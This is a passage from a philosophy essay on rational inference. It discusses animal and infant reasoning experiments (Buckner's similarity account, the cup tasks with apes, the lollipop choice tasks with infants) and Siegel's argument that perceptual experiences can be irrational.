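Paul Bello, commenting on Laukaityte and Colombo's post, doubts that the continuum exists. He argues that deliberate reasoning is generally more flexible than subpersonal processing and may use more abstract representations. His main point is that a person who reasons manipulates premises according to rules, whereas the results of subpersonal processing simply come to mind. They seem to him to be different capacities, which a creature either has or lacks, and he does not see how to place them on one scale.

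His point about flexibility is compatible with a continuum, because flexibility comes in degrees. The point about agency is harder to answer. Kirk Ludwig and Wade Munroe make a similar argument, according to a review of the collection *Inference and Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They argue that an inference differs from a mere sequence of thoughts because someone takes the step, and that parts of a person cannot take steps in that sense. They object to calling the visual system's computations inferences, but not to theories on which those computations resemble inferences. If that were the whole dispute, it would only be about how to use the word "inference".

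The disagreement is about more than a word if only the steps that people take themselves can be rational or irrational. The philosopher Mark Richard offers a way to hold people responsible without this restriction. A man finds that a light won't go on, and it occurs to him that he probably pulled out a wire when he changed the bulb. He didn't perform the process that produced the thought, but he can check it, keep it or reject it, so others can hold him responsible for what he does with it. Boghossian replies that this makes the man responsible for the result and not for the reasoning, and that checking the thought would take explicit reasoning. Both points are fair. Boghossian can still criticise the man in the queue for never asking whether a soft voice is any evidence of kindness, but Siegel would also criticise the step the man took before he could ask.

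## Can animals and infants judge rationally without language?

The man in the post office cannot say why he thinks the clerk is kind, but a friend could ask him whether a soft voice is evidence of kindness, and he could think it over. Nobody can ask a chimpanzee or an eight-month-old baby that question. If rational judgment needs words, either to state the premises or to question them, then neither ever judges rationally, however sensibly it behaves.

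Psychologists who study animals tend to treat this as a question for experiment. In *Rationality*, an entry in an encyclopedia of animal cognition, Blaisdell (2018) sees no reason to define rationality in advance as a human trait, although he accepts that the kinds of reasoning researchers look for in animals come from the study of people. According to Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, these psychologists largely agree that many animals make inferences but disagree about which ones.

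The notion of inference used here comes from David Premack, who contrasted it with associative learning in 1995. An animal that learns by association connects two events it has perceived, such as a bell and a meal, and the connection can be arbitrary. An animal that infers either goes from something it perceives to something it only imagines, or looks for the cause of something unexplained. This contrast suggests two practical tests. Association usually builds up gradually, so an animal that solves a new problem on the first trial probably didn't rely on it. And an animal that understands causes should do better when a cue is causally connected to the food, as when food rattles in a shaken cup, than when the cue is arbitrary.

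### Why language might be necessary

The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the view that creatures without language cannot make rational inferences "Classical Inferentialism." He opposes it, but serious arguments support it. The lecture slides *Natural Assessments in Animal Cognition* attribute two of these arguments to the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez.

One argument is empirical. Anyone who has mastered the rule "P or Q; not P; therefore Q" should be able to apply it to food, rivals and hiding places. Bermúdez thinks animals show no such general competence. They succeed at particular tasks, often after an experimenter has rewarded them for the right behaviour, and he regards these successes as conditioned responses.

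The other argument is that a creature that thinks only in mental images or maps cannot reason deductively, even if they guide it very well. On this view, deductive reasoning requires considering how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another, so the creature must be able to examine its thoughts. A sentence has parts and an arrangement that the creature can examine, but an image or map does not allow this kind of examination.

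Bermúdez accepts explanations of animal behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires if the behaviour is flexible enough. This means that the same stimulus does not always trigger it, it can take different forms, and it depends on the individual's past experience. He also suggests that animals can use pairs of contrary properties, such as "present" and "absent", as a substitute for logic. Instead of thinking "the food is not in the left cup", an ape can represent the food as absent from the left cup. It can then do much of what a reasoner does with "not" without a word or concept for it.

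A weakness of the empirical argument is that people often lack general competence too. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and must choose which to turn over to test a rule. Most choose wrongly when the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, but correctly when it is that a sealed letter has a 50-lire stamp, although the two rules have the same logical form. Melis concludes that most people's everyday deductions do not proceed purely by logical form. Bermúdez could answer that someone who fails the vowel version can study the logical rule and then apply it to anything. That is a real difference between people and apes, but it shows what people can learn to do, and most people who succeed at the stamp version have never studied logic.

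The argument about the medium of thought is harder to answer. Several philosophers reject its starting point. Newen and Sreckovic, for example, deny in *Rethinking Inference* both that thought requires language and that inference requires explicitly following a rule. But anyone who rejects that starting point needs to explain how a creature could grasp that one thought supports another without inspecting either of them.

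### Judging by likeness

Buckner tries to supply that explanation in a 2019 paper on the lowest bounds of rational inference, focusing on practical inference, which ends in a decision about what to do. On the textbook picture, a cat that wants to reach a shed roof would have to combine that desire with a belief about the width of the gap and conclude that it should jump. Buckner borrows Davidson's idea that a practical inference is fundamentally a judgment about what category something belongs to, so the cat only has to classify this jump as one to make.

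Categorizing means treating different things as the same, and it requires no words. *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) gives the example of an animal that recognises a new substance as edible. Categorizing also lets a creature predict properties it hasn't perceived. Anyone who classifies an object as an apple can expect it to taste a certain way and to bruise if dropped.

Buckner next proposes that the classification can rest on similarity. *Natural Assessments in Animal Cognition* illustrates an earlier version of this idea with a cat facing an unfamiliar jump. From its many past jumps, the cat has built up a rough standard for what a successful one is like, including how the gap looks, how the body moves and how the jump feels. It compares the present situation with that standard and jumps if the match is close enough. If two landing places are within reach, it chooses the one that matches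 better.

Buckner adds two conditions that the jump must also meet to be rational. They correspond to two things people mean when they call a judgment rational.

A judgment is psychologically rational, in his sense, if the agent's reasons explain it. The assessment of similarity must therefore be sensitive to the internal structure of those reasons, including how the agent represents things. Suppose a dog hides from a white van because it looks like the one that goes to the vet. The van belongs to a neighbour who feeds the dog biscuits, but the dog has never connected the two. The dog fears the van as the one that goes to the vet, so describing it only as the neighbour's van would not explain why the dog hides.

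A judgment is epistemically rational if it is justified, which requires the features that the agent matches to fit the structure of its environment. If white vans in that street usually do go to the vet, the dog has matched a useful feature. This half of Buckner's account resembles the ecological standard that Laukaityte and Colombo apply to inference in general, but Buckner separates justification from the question of what explains the behaviour.

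Separating the two conditions is useful because a judgment can meet one without meeting the other. Dretske's bird flew away from a harmless butterfly that looked like a poisonous one. The bird's reason explains what it did, so its judgment can meet the psychological condition. Whether the judgment also meets the epistemic condition depends on how many of the local orange-winged butterflies are poisonous. If harmless mimics spread through the forest, the judgment would become worse even though nothing in the bird had changed.

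One worry is that similarity simply causes the animal's behavior, leaving the animal no control over it. The cat cannot say why a jump looks right, and may be unable to tell which features count. Buckner accepts that such judgments are opaque, but argues that an animal can be sensitive to the assessment itself. A cat that registers a poor match can hesitate, look again or find another route, which gives it some control over a judgment whose grounds it cannot inspect. Buckner sees this as a way to vindicate John Locke's idea that people can intuitively grasp a rational connection between thoughts.

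### A number for similarity

Psychologists have made the notion of similarity precise. In the exemplar model associated with Robert Nosofsky, a creature stores the individual items it has met, with their categories, and compares each new item with all of them. The model treats items as points in a space whose dimensions might be colour, size and smell. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

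similarity = e^(−distance)

An item at distance 0 has a similarity of 1, and the figure shrinks quickly towards zero as the distance grows. Suppose a monkey finds an unfamiliar berry. It remembers two foods, at distances 1 and 2 from the berry, and two things that turned out not to be food, at distances 2 and 3. The model adds up the similarities on each side and works out the foods' share of the total:

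foods: e⁻¹ + e⁻² ≈ 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503

non-foods: e⁻² + e⁻³ ≈ 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.185

probability of "food": 0.503 ÷ (0.503 + 0.185) ≈ 0.73

The nearest memory, the food at distance 1, contributes more than the other three items together. The 0.73 is the predicted rate at which the monkey will treat such a berry as food, not the monkey's estimate of how likely the berry is to be edible. It would be the same if every berry of this kind were poisonous. The formula therefore describes a process that could meet Buckner's conditions, but it does not guarantee that the process meets either one.

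### Food in cups

The best-known test of animal inference appears to involve logical inference more than judgments of similarity. In an experiment Josep Call published in 2004, great apes saw two empty cups. The experimenter then hid the cups behind a screen and put food in one of them, so the apes knew that one cup held food but not which. When the experimenter removed the screen and showed that one cup was empty, many apes immediately chose the other without checking either cup first. Engelmann and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with 16 chimpanzees. Melis reports that 14 of them did well above chance, and that the group chose correctly in 95 per cent of trials.

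A person in the ape's place might think that the food is in the left or the right cup, that it is not in the left, and that it is therefore in the right. But the ape might simply have learned to avoid any cup it has seen to be empty. To rule this out, an experimenter can use a version in which the animal never sees an empty cup. For example, she could hide a grape in one cup and a piece of banana in the other, then let the ape see that she has taken the banana. An ape that wants the grape must keep track of which food went where. Animals have succeeded in variations of this general kind, which makes the avoidance explanation much less plausible.

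Susan Carey and her colleagues suggest a subtler explanation, that the ape may never represent the two cups as alternatives of which exactly one must hold the food. It may guess that the food is on the left, see that the left cup is empty and make a new guess. Or it may treat both cups as places worth searching and try the one that remains, with no more confidence than before. In the two-cup task, an ape using either strategy would choose the same cup as one that deduced where the food was.

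Engelmann and colleagues therefore added a three-cup task. They put one piece of apple behind a screen that hid cup A, and another behind a screen that hid cups B and C, so A was certain to contain apple while B and C each had an even chance. The chimpanzees chose A in only 51 per cent of trials. The researchers compared this with a chance level of 50 per cent and took it to cast doubt on whether chimpanzees use logical thought to solve even the two-cup task.

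Melis questions the comparison with 50 per cent, since an animal choosing at random among three cups would pick A only a third of the time. But the guessing hypothesis does predict 50 per cent. An ape that guessed where the second piece was, and then treated its guess as settled, would think it had two equally good cups and would choose A about half the time. The result is very close to that.

His main objection is more persuasive. Logic is about which propositions follow from which, whereas reasoning is about how a creature finds things out and manages its beliefs. A thinker can make a valid inference and still be unsure of the conclusion, because she doubts a premise or can't quite see that the conclusion follows. She can also be almost certain of a conclusion that does not follow deductively, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. So an animal's hesitation or mistakes are poor evidence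 that it has not reasoned deductively.

The three-cup task also differs from tasks in which the ape sees an empty cup and can rule it out. Here the ape cannot rule out any cup and has to compare a certain reward with an uncertain one, which apes sometimes struggle to do in other experiments. Inferring "there is food in A" from "there is food in A, and in B or C" is logically trivial, but knowing to make that inference requires a judgment about chances. Melis adds that people who fail university logic exercises may still reason deductively in easy cases.

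This shows that failure with three cups doesn't settle how apes succeed with two, though it doesn't show that they succeed by deduction, and Melis doesn't claim that it does. The guessing hypothesis still has the advantage of predicting a particular score, whereas an appeal to difficulty predicts only that the score will be lower. Melis points out that a few chimpanzees chose A about 75 per cent of the time, which would be hard to explain if every ape guessed. But the highest scores in any group will include some luck, so those individuals would need to be tested again. Some other evidence favours the apes. When food can fall from either exit of a forked tube, a creature that sees both possibilities should cover both exits, and at least two chimpanzees have passed this test.

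On Buckner's account, an ape that has often searched one place in vain and found food in another might classify the cups as a similar situation and reach for the remaining one. Similarity can therefore produce the right choice on a first trial, without training on the task. If apes do choose this way, they should perform worse as the arrangement becomes less like anything in their past, whereas someone applying a logical rule should do equally well with any materials. By that test, though, the people who failed with vowels and succeeded with stamps were not applying a logical rule either.

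### Declining a difficult trial

Buckner's claim about control needs a different sort of evidence, because it concerns how an animal handles its own judgments. The relevant experiments let animals decline to answer. In a design that goes back to Smith and colleagues (1997), as Melis summarises it, the animal sees a pattern of dots and learns to choose one symbol when it is dense and another when it is sparse. Correct answers earn a reward, while mistakes lead to a pause in which the animal can earn nothing. Once it makes mistakes only on borderline patterns, the experimenter adds a third symbol, which skips to the next trial. People and some other animals choose this symbol selectively, for patterns near the boundary.

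It is tempting to say that the animal knows it is unsure. But the exemplar model suggests a cheaper explanation. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and the pause cost 1, and suppose that skipping is worth 0.2, because it brings the next trial sooner:

clear pattern, 0.9 chance of being right: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so answer

borderline pattern, 0.5 chance of being right: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so skip

An animal that had learned what each response usually earned for each density would skip at the right times. It would treat "medium" as a third kind of pattern with its own correct symbol, and would not need to register anything about its own state.

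An animal that skips difficult trials may only have learned to associate certain densities with the third symbol. One way to exclude this is to withhold the rewards and pauses until the end of a long block of trials, so that the animal can't learn which densities lead to pauses. Another is to switch to a new task, such as one with musical notes, and see whether the animal skips the first difficult trials, before it can associate the notes with the third symbol. A memory test would be stronger still. If the animal must accept or decline the test before any options appear, nothing on the screen distinguishes a picture it remembers from one it has forgotten. If it accepts the tests it would pass and declines the ones it would fail, it must be using something about its own memory.

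Even passing these tests would not show that the animal thinks about its thoughts. Melis explains selective skipping by what Joëlle Proust calls epistemic feelings, signals of how smoothly a mental process is going. A clear pattern produces a feeling of being right that nudges the animal to answer, and a borderline one produces a feeling of uncertainty that makes it hesitate.

*Natural Assessments in Animal Cognition* describes a similar arrangement for a dolphin that has to classify sounds. The dolphin compares the sound with those it has classified successfully before. It then compares the strength of that match with the usual strength in such tasks, and uses the result to decide whether to bail out. This second comparison is also one of similarity, but it assesses the dolphin's own response rather than the sound. This is roughly the control that Buckner needs. However, a dolphin that simply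 tended to do something else whenever two responses were equally weak would behave in much the same way, and only tests that vary the dolphin's state while keeping the sound constant could distinguish the two explanations.

### Lollipops and ping-pong balls

*A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions* (Schulze and Hertwig, 2021) reviews experiments that test infants on a different kind of judgment, inferring what a collection contains from a sample, or the reverse. In one by Xu and Garcia (2008), babies of about eight months watched an experimenter take five red and white balls from a closed box, one at a time and without looking. She then revealed the contents. Babies looked longer when the sample did not match the box, for instance when mostly red balls had come from a box of mostly white ones. Since babies tend to look longer at what they don't expect, this suggests that the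 sample had led them to expect something about the box.

Two further findings count against the possibility that the babies noticed only that the colours in the sample looked unlike those in the box, which would be a superficial judgment of similarity unrelated to chance. Eleven-month-olds ignore balls that nobody could have drawn because Velcro strips held them in place. Babies of the same age are also sensitive to whether the experimenter could see into the box while choosing. A mostly red sample from a mostly white box is surprising if she drew it blindly, but not if she was picking out red balls on purpose. The colours match equally badly in both cases, so a comparison of colours alone can't explain the difference.

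Looking longer is still not the same as deciding anything. Denison and Xu (2014) gave eleven-month-olds a choice. The babies saw two jars of pink and black lollipops, the experimenter took one lollipop from each, and the babies could go for one of the two. A baby who likes pink should choose the lollipop from the jar with the larger share of pink. But in many arrangements the jar with the larger share also has the larger number, so the baby could simply prefer the jar with more pink in it. To separate the two, an experimenter might use jars like these:

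first jar: 8 pink, 2 black, so 80 per cent pink

second jar: 16 pink, 64 black, so 20 per cent pink

Babies would prefer the second jar if they went by number and the first if they went by proportion. According to Schulze and Hertwig, the choice experiments show that infants go by proportion. Some of the experiments also included green lollipops as a neutral third colour, so that the experimenter could change the share of pink lollipops without changing the number of black ones. This helps rule out the possibility that infants simply avoid the jar with more black lollipops.

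Adults often do badly at problems about probability, which makes these results hard to believe. Schulze and Hertwig attribute the contrast partly to how experimenters present the problems. Adults usually get numbers and descriptions, while babies and animals get boxes, balls and repeated draws, and people of any age may handle what they experience differently from what they read. In almost all the infant studies, the babies were also already familiar with the materials or the procedure. Association alone doesn't explain their success, since a baby can't work out which balls the Velcro rules out just from being familiar with balls, but the familiarity does suggest that the skill is specific to a certain kind of situation. Bermúdez would point out that this is still far from general competence with rules, though on Buckner's account a judgment can be rational without that competence.

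### What the chimpanzee takes as support

Some philosophers, including Matthew Boyle and Christine Korsgaard, hold that responding to evidence requires thinking of it as evidence. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (2023), Melis and Monsó reject the conclusion that only humans have rational beliefs. In a later paper, Melis defends a different view from Buckner's of what is essential to inference. He confines his account to the personal level. He treats an inference as something a chimpanzee does, and he aims to reconstruct what the chimpanzee thinks, not what its visual system computes.

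Melis argues that human and animal inference have a common core. An ape looking for food among cups starts with representations that can be accurate or inaccurate, accepts them because of what it sees, and infers a further one from them. If it had guessed that the food was on the left and then sees that the left cup is empty, it replaces one representation with another. It need not think that its earlier representation was wrong, since all its thoughts can be about cups and food. Melis conjectures that people and apes manage their representations in a way that aims at accuracy and coherence, even if they cannot think about either.

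Unlike Siegel, he also wants to keep Boghossian's taking condition. He thinks Carroll's regress threatens any version in which taking is an attitude towards a proposition, so he looks for a kind of taking that is not such an attitude. This kind of taking has an outer and an inner side.

Seen from outside, the thinker must have dispositions that serve accuracy and coherence. Melis adapts an example from Errol Lord about Sam, who hates Real Madrid. Sam learns that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. Her premise supports her conclusion because the two teams were playing each other, but only by accident, since she would have concluded that Real Madrid lost from almost anything. To infer properly, she must be disposed not to draw the conclusion from premises that give it no reasonable support. She must also be ready to give it up if she loses a premise and has no other grounds.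 An experimenter could test apes for this readiness. If an ape learned that the cup it saw as empty had a hidden compartment, it should become less determined to choose the other cup.

Melis suggests that a thinker experiences taking the premises to support the conclusion as an epistemic feeling, like the one that guides the animal with the dot patterns. Considering the premises prompts her to draw the conclusion and gives her a sense that the step is good. She goes ahead if the feeling is strong and may hold back if it is weak. Because the feeling is not a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it adds no premise to the tortoise's list.

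Such feelings are unreliable guides to validity. In research by Thompson and colleagues (2011), people's feelings followed the plausibility of a conclusion more closely than the validity of the argument for it, and telling people to take their time did not help them with some of the inferences. Melis replies that many of the participants probably had no firm grasp of what validity is, that feelings only have to give rough initial guidance, and that they can improve with practice. This is a fair defence against the charge of unreliability, but a smooth transition between thoughts need not be an inference. Boghossian's depressive, who thinks of the world's suffering whenever he notices he is having fun, may find that the gloomy thought comes very easily and feels right. We can't use the feeling to distinguish his case from an inference, so we have to use the dispositions.

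### Can similarity give a reason?

David Hume thought that all arguments from experience are founded on similarity. For example, people expect a new loaf to nourish them because it resembles loaves that nourished them before. He meant this as a description of how minds work, and doubted that anything could justify the expectation. For Buckner, a berry's resemblance to past food must be able to count in favour of eating it, as well as explain why an animal does so.

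The trouble is that everything resembles everything else in some respect, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman insisted. In the exemplar model this shows up in the way distance depends on attention. Suppose the monkey's new berry smells exactly like a food it remembers but is 4 units away from it in colour, and has exactly the colour of something inedible but is 4 units away from it in smell. The model multiplies each difference by the share of attention that the monkey gives to that dimension:

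equal attention: both memories at distance 2, probability of "food" 0.50

three quarters on smell: food at distance 1, non-food at 3, probability about 0.88

three quarters on colour: food at distance 3, non-food at 1, probability about 0.12

The same berry, memories and formula lead to opposite decisions depending on whether the monkey compares smell or colour. If smell indicates what is edible in this forest and colour does not, a berry that smells like the edible ones it remembers gives the monkey a reason to eat it, while a match in colour doesn't. So similarity gives a reason only in respects that matter, and the formula doesn't determine which those are.

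In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of a woman called Linda that fits their image of a feminist. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller in the movement is also a bank teller. They have apparently judged how well Linda matches a type and given the answer as a probability. A forager seldom has to choose between "this is a berry" and "this is a berry and it is ripe", so the same habit could serve it well. Buckner can therefore say that fit with the environment is what matters, and that people go wrong here because they are using a useful process outside the environment it fits.

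Fit can be accidental, however. A monkey that always attended to smell, and would do so even in a forest where smell meant nothing, would be much like Sam, who happened to be right about Real Madrid. Melis's condition on dispositions suggests a further requirement that the monkey's attention depend on how well smell has indicated food, so that it would shift if smell stopped being informative. A match in smell would then influence the monkey because smell indicates food, which is close to what Dretske wanted when he required learning.

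But associative learning can also shift attention after enough bad meals. A change after a single informative event would favour inference. If a monkey saw someone rub the scent of ripe fruit onto a stone and at once stopped trusting that smell on other stones nearby, it would be treating the smell as evidence that had lost its value. If it stopped only after finding fifty scented stones without fruit, a gradually weakening association would explain its behaviour equally well.

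## Can a perceptual experience be irrational?

So far we have considered the rationality of judgments and choices, such as the man's view of the clerk or an ape's choice of a cup. When a stick in water looks bent, the look is an experience rather than a judgment or a choice. On the traditional view, experiences can give a person reasons for her beliefs but are themselves arational. Siegel (2017) disagrees, arguing in *The Rationality of Perception* that perceptual experiences, and the processes that produce them, can be rational or irrational.

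Siegel uses "perceptual experience" to mean the kind of conscious state people are usually in when they perceive something, and can also be in when they hallucinate. She does not think this state is a belief. Someone who turns away from a skyscraper immediately stops having the experience but still believes the skyscraper is there. So the thesis that experiences can be irrational goes beyond the familiar point that people can form irrational beliefs about what they see.

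### Jill and Jack

The argument starts from a puzzle, which Siegel presents through an invented case in *1. An epistemic puzzle*. Jill fears, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, his expression is neutral, and anyone else would see it as neutral, but her fear makes his face look angry to her. She has no idea that the fear has affected her perception. She believes what she sees, rather than jumping to a conclusion from a face that looks neutral to her. The puzzle is whether it is reasonable for her to become more confident that Jack is angry.

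It seems reasonable for Jill to believe what she sees. Someone who wants to know whether there is mustard in the fridge can open the door and look, and as far as Jill can tell, she is doing the same sort of thing. But her fear was unreasonable before she saw Jack, and since then it has only changed how he looks to her. It would be odd if an unreasonable fear could become reasonable by producing its own evidence.

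Siegel finds the same structure in a probably apocryphal story about early microscope users who believed that sperm cells contain embryos. Suppose one of them held this theory on poor grounds, and seemed to see an embryo in a cell because he favoured the theory. If this experience supports his belief that the cell contains an embryo as well as experiences usually support beliefs, he now has an excellent case for the theory, because its truth would best explain the embryo. Gaining support for a theory in this way looks like confirmation bias.

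Siegel calls experiences like these hijacked. In *Reply to Ori Beck*, she defines hijacking as giving too much weight to a person's prior outlook and too little to what reaches the senses. So an expectation can influence an experience without hijacking it. For example, if Jack had just shouted at Jill over the phone and she then met him in a dark corridor, it might be proper for her expectation to affect how she sees his shadowy face.

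### Justification whatever the cause

Those who think Jill may believe her eyes often accept phenomenal conservatism. Siegel, in *Epistemic Charge*, defines this as the thesis that having an experience with content P, where P is a claim about the external world, is enough to give someone prima facie justification for believing P. Michael Huemer, the philosopher most closely associated with the view, has a more general principle that also covers memories and intuitions. On this principle, if it seems to someone that P and she has no defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing P. A defeater is a consideration available to her that removes or weakens the support. For example, once she learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall, the wall's looking red no longer supports the belief that it is red.

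The principle places no condition on how the seeming came about. Jack's face looks angry to Jill and she has no defeater, so on this principle she has some justification for believing that he is angry. If a friend convinces her that her fear affects how she sees him, she acquires a defeater. Siegel notes in *Rational Evaluability and Perceptual Farce* that philosophers on both sides agree about this second case. They disagree only about the case in which Jill doesn't know that her fear affects how she sees him.

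Siegel defends what she calls the Downgrade Thesis for that version of Jill's case. On this view, fears, beliefs and other states that help produce an experience can take away some or all of its power to support beliefs, even if the person is unaware of their influence. Jill's experience therefore gives her less reason to think that Jack is angry than an ordinary experience of an angry face would.

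One might object that Jill is doing the best she can. In *Symposium on The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel accepts that blaming her would be out of place, but distinguishes blame from rational standing, which is how rational a person is. Someone who has all the information she needs to solve a logic puzzle but reasons badly with it may also be doing her best. Blaming her would be pointless, but her reasoning is still poor.

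This answers the protest, but conservatives have a better argument. Jill could have a double who has exactly the same experience because her Jack really is scowling. Everything seems the same to both women, so it is natural to think they have the same evidence. Siegel has to say that Jill has less support for her belief because of something neither woman could detect. People readily accept this about beliefs. Two jurors can be equally sure that a defendant is guilty, one because she listened to the evidence and the other out of spite that he doesn't recognise in himself. Only the first juror's belief is well founded. The question is whether experiences are like beliefs in this respect, or are starting points whose support for other mental states does not depend on how they arose.

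### What would weaken the experience?

If Jill's experience has lost some of its power, something must explain the loss. In *3. Weakening the power of experience*, Siegel considers several explanations that don't involve inference.

One suggestion is that Jill has a defeater after all, because she could notice that what she sees is just what she feared. Siegel points out in *2. (Ir)rational perception* (2017) that this would undermine far too many experiences. Jill also expected to wake up in her own house that morning, and her experience of doing so would be suspect too if matching an expectation were enough.

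Reliabilists offer another explanation. They judge a way of forming beliefs by how often it leads to the truth, and people's fears are often false. Siegel objects that this doesn't identify what is wrong with using the experience to confirm the suspicion. Suppose someone infers Y from X and then uses Y to become surer of X. Her reasoning is circular, but it seems just as likely to lead to the truth as the process that first led her to believe X.

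Reliabilists can reply that a process should also keep a person's confidence in line with how often she is right. Suppose that suspicions like Jill's are correct 3 times in 10. Suppose also that an angry man looks angry to an ordinary observer 9 times in 10, and a calm man only 1 time in 10, while to Jill every man she suspects looks angry. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a man is angry, given that he looks angry, is:

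ordinary observer: (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

Jill: (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.30

Jack's angry look should not change Jill's confidence that he is angry, because he would have looked angry to her even if he weren't. This is a good reason to think that the experience is weaker evidence than usual, however her fear produced it. A conservative could still say that Jill, who knows none of these figures, is justified in relying on how he looks.

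Siegel herself explains the case by proposing that Jill's experience can be the conclusion of an inference. That inference would be bad in two standard ways she identifies, because it starts from an unfounded suspicion and gives too little weight to Jack's neutral face. Siegel offers a "constructive defense", which tries to make sense of the idea that people could infer their experiences, but she does not claim to have shown that her explanation is better than all its rivals. A review of *The Rationality of Perception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the worry that this mere possibility may not fit the facts about human minds, in which case it is unclear what it implies about how anyone should form beliefs.

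### Epistemic charge

The Downgrade Thesis alone doesn't make an experience irrational. One reader of Siegel's first post on the puzzle accepts that Jill's experience supports her belief less than usual, but denies that the experience can be warranted or unwarranted. Siegel replies that the traditional view is appealing largely because it treats experience as a basic kind of evidence, whose power doesn't depend on anything else. If its power does depend on Jill's fear, there is less reason to exempt it from assessment. That is true, but a dented thermometer also provides weaker evidence without being irrational, so Siegel needs a positive reason to treat experiences differently.

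Siegel introduces the term "epistemic charge". An experience has epistemic charge if merely having it makes a person more rational or less rational in some respect. The states that led to the experience can alter its charge, and the experience can pass the charge on to beliefs based on it. She borrows the term from electricity because an electric charge can also be positive or negative and can move from one thing to another.

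Her example is Vivek, a performer whose vanity makes the neutral faces in his audience look approving to him. On this account, his inflated opinion of himself is ill founded and gives his experience a negative charge, and the experience in turn gives a negative charge to his growing confidence that people love his act. The charge attaches to particular parts of what he sees. When he looks at a woman in the front row, his vanity affects how he sees her expression but not her hair colour, so he can still rely on what he sees of her hair colour.

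An ordinary experience, such as seeing the mustard in the fridge, has a positive baseline charge. Bad inferences can lower that charge or even make it negative, while a good inference could raise it. If Jill had good reason to expect Jack to be angry, her experience in the dark corridor might give her stronger support for believing that he was angry than his shadowy face alone could have.

Siegel describes two ways the baseline and a bad influence might combine. Vivek's vanity might outweigh the normal positive charge of his experience, or it might prevent the experience from having that charge at all. The first option is close to phenomenal conservatism, since on both views the experience gives Vivek some justification. But phenomenal conservatives do not think that vanity he is unaware of can outweigh that justification.

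One of Siegel's two suggestions about why an experience would have a charge is that it is the conclusion of an inference. The philosopher Harmen Ghijsen objects that, on this view, if a demon planted an experience in someone's mind, it could not be assessed as rational or irrational, although it seems as good a candidate for irrationality as any. Siegel asks why such an experience should count against a person whose own mind did nothing to produce it, which seems a fair reply.

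Her other suggestion is that experiences have a charge because they present the world as being a certain way, and so belong to a person's outlook. This would distinguish Vivek from the thermometer, which has no outlook. It would also give nearly every experience a charge, including that of the woman at the pond, to whom the stick looks bent. That doesn't make her irrational, because the process behind an ordinary illusion can be arational even if the resulting experience is not, and she knows not to rely on how the stick looks.

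### Guns and pliers

Whether an experience can be irrational could matter in court. In American law, someone who claims self-defence must have reasonably believed that he was in immediate danger. Jurors are supposed to ask what a reasonable person would have believed in his circumstances. Suppose a defendant attacked a black man because the object in the man's hand looked like a gun, and it looked that way only because the defendant unconsciously presumes that black men are dangerous. His belief may seem reasonable if jurors imagine a reasonable person having the same experience. But if the experience is itself irrational, they need not imagine this, because a reasonable person would not have inferred it from a racist presumption.

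Siegel bases a similar case on psychological experiments, including one published by Payne in 2001. Participants see a man's face, black or white, and then an object that they must quickly classify as a gun or a tool. They are more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after seeing a black face. In Siegel's version, a participant sees a pair of pliers that looks like a gun to him.

Siegel stipulates that last detail. The experiments record which answer people give, and she accepts that the results are compatible with a change in experience but do not establish one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a participant shown pliers answers "gun" in 20 of 100 trials after white faces and in 30 of 100 after black faces. In the ten extra trials, the pliers may have looked like a gun to the participant. Or she may have glimpsed something metallic, without seeing what it was, and guessed that it was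 a gun because the face made her think of one. Or she may have seen the pliers clearly and pressed the wrong key in her hurry. Her score would be the same in all three cases. An experimenter could learn more by letting her change her answer without time pressure, since she would correct it at once if she had merely pressed the wrong key.

So these experiments show biased judgment, but not irrational experience. Siegel's thesis is still tenable because she claims only that experiences can be irrational, and a stipulated case is enough to ask what would follow if one were. Such a case does not show that anyone has ever been in Jill's position.

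### Nobody chooses what they see

According to some objections to Siegel, experience is the wrong kind of state to assess as rational or irrational, however it came about.

Ernest Sosa once wrote that experiences are too passive to have rational standing, though he later gave up this view. Siegel replies that many beliefs are just as passive. People find themselves believing that it's time for lunch or that the music is too loud. A defender of Sosa's earlier view might say that a person could have reached these beliefs by deliberating, whereas nobody can reach an experience that way. Siegel answers with the example of a toddler who, after much effort, has put on her own socks and knows that she has. The toddler is too young to deliberate, but her belief counts towards her rationality as much as an adult's would.

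A related objection is that nobody can revise an experience in response to criticism. If Jill learns what her fear has done, Jack's face may go on looking angry. Siegel distinguishes three ways of revising a mental state:

- A person can revise it by deliberation. This doesn't work for experiences, but it doesn't work for some beliefs either. In Capgras syndrome, people believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and nobody can talk them out of it. Their belief is still a clear example of irrationality.
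- She can disown it by no longer relying on it in thought and action. Jill can do this with her experience.
- She can change the habits that produce it. Someone who moves to a place where everyone has the same hair and eye colour can practise attending to the distances between people's features, and their faces may come to look different to her.

Alison Springle objects to this use of delusions. She thinks they count as beliefs only because they belong to a class of states that people can normally revise by deliberation. Siegel responds that many normal beliefs aren't revisable in this way. A small child sees someone take her coat off its hook and concludes that the babysitter is taking her to the playground, but she can hardly deliberate about it. Siegel finds it more plausible that the child's beliefs are open to assessment because the child herself is. But that can't be the whole explanation,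 because the child's sneezes are also hers and aren't open to assessment. Siegel still needs the idea that beliefs and experiences, unlike sneezes, belong to an outlook on the world.

Siegel's treatment of disowned experiences is more convincing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads pointing in different directions make two equal lines look unequal. Someone who knows about the illusion and ignores how the lines look has nothing left to correct. But if Vivek learns that faces look approving to him because of his vanity, and they keep looking that way for the same reason, she thinks some irrationality remains. She compares him to someone who disowns his disrespect for another person but can't shed the attitudes that go with it. A conservative could agree that something is still wrong with Vivek but say that the problem is his vanity, not his experience.

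### Who draws the inference?

Other critics concentrate on inference. They doubt that Jill infers her experience, which would undermine Siegel's explanation without showing that experiences are arational.

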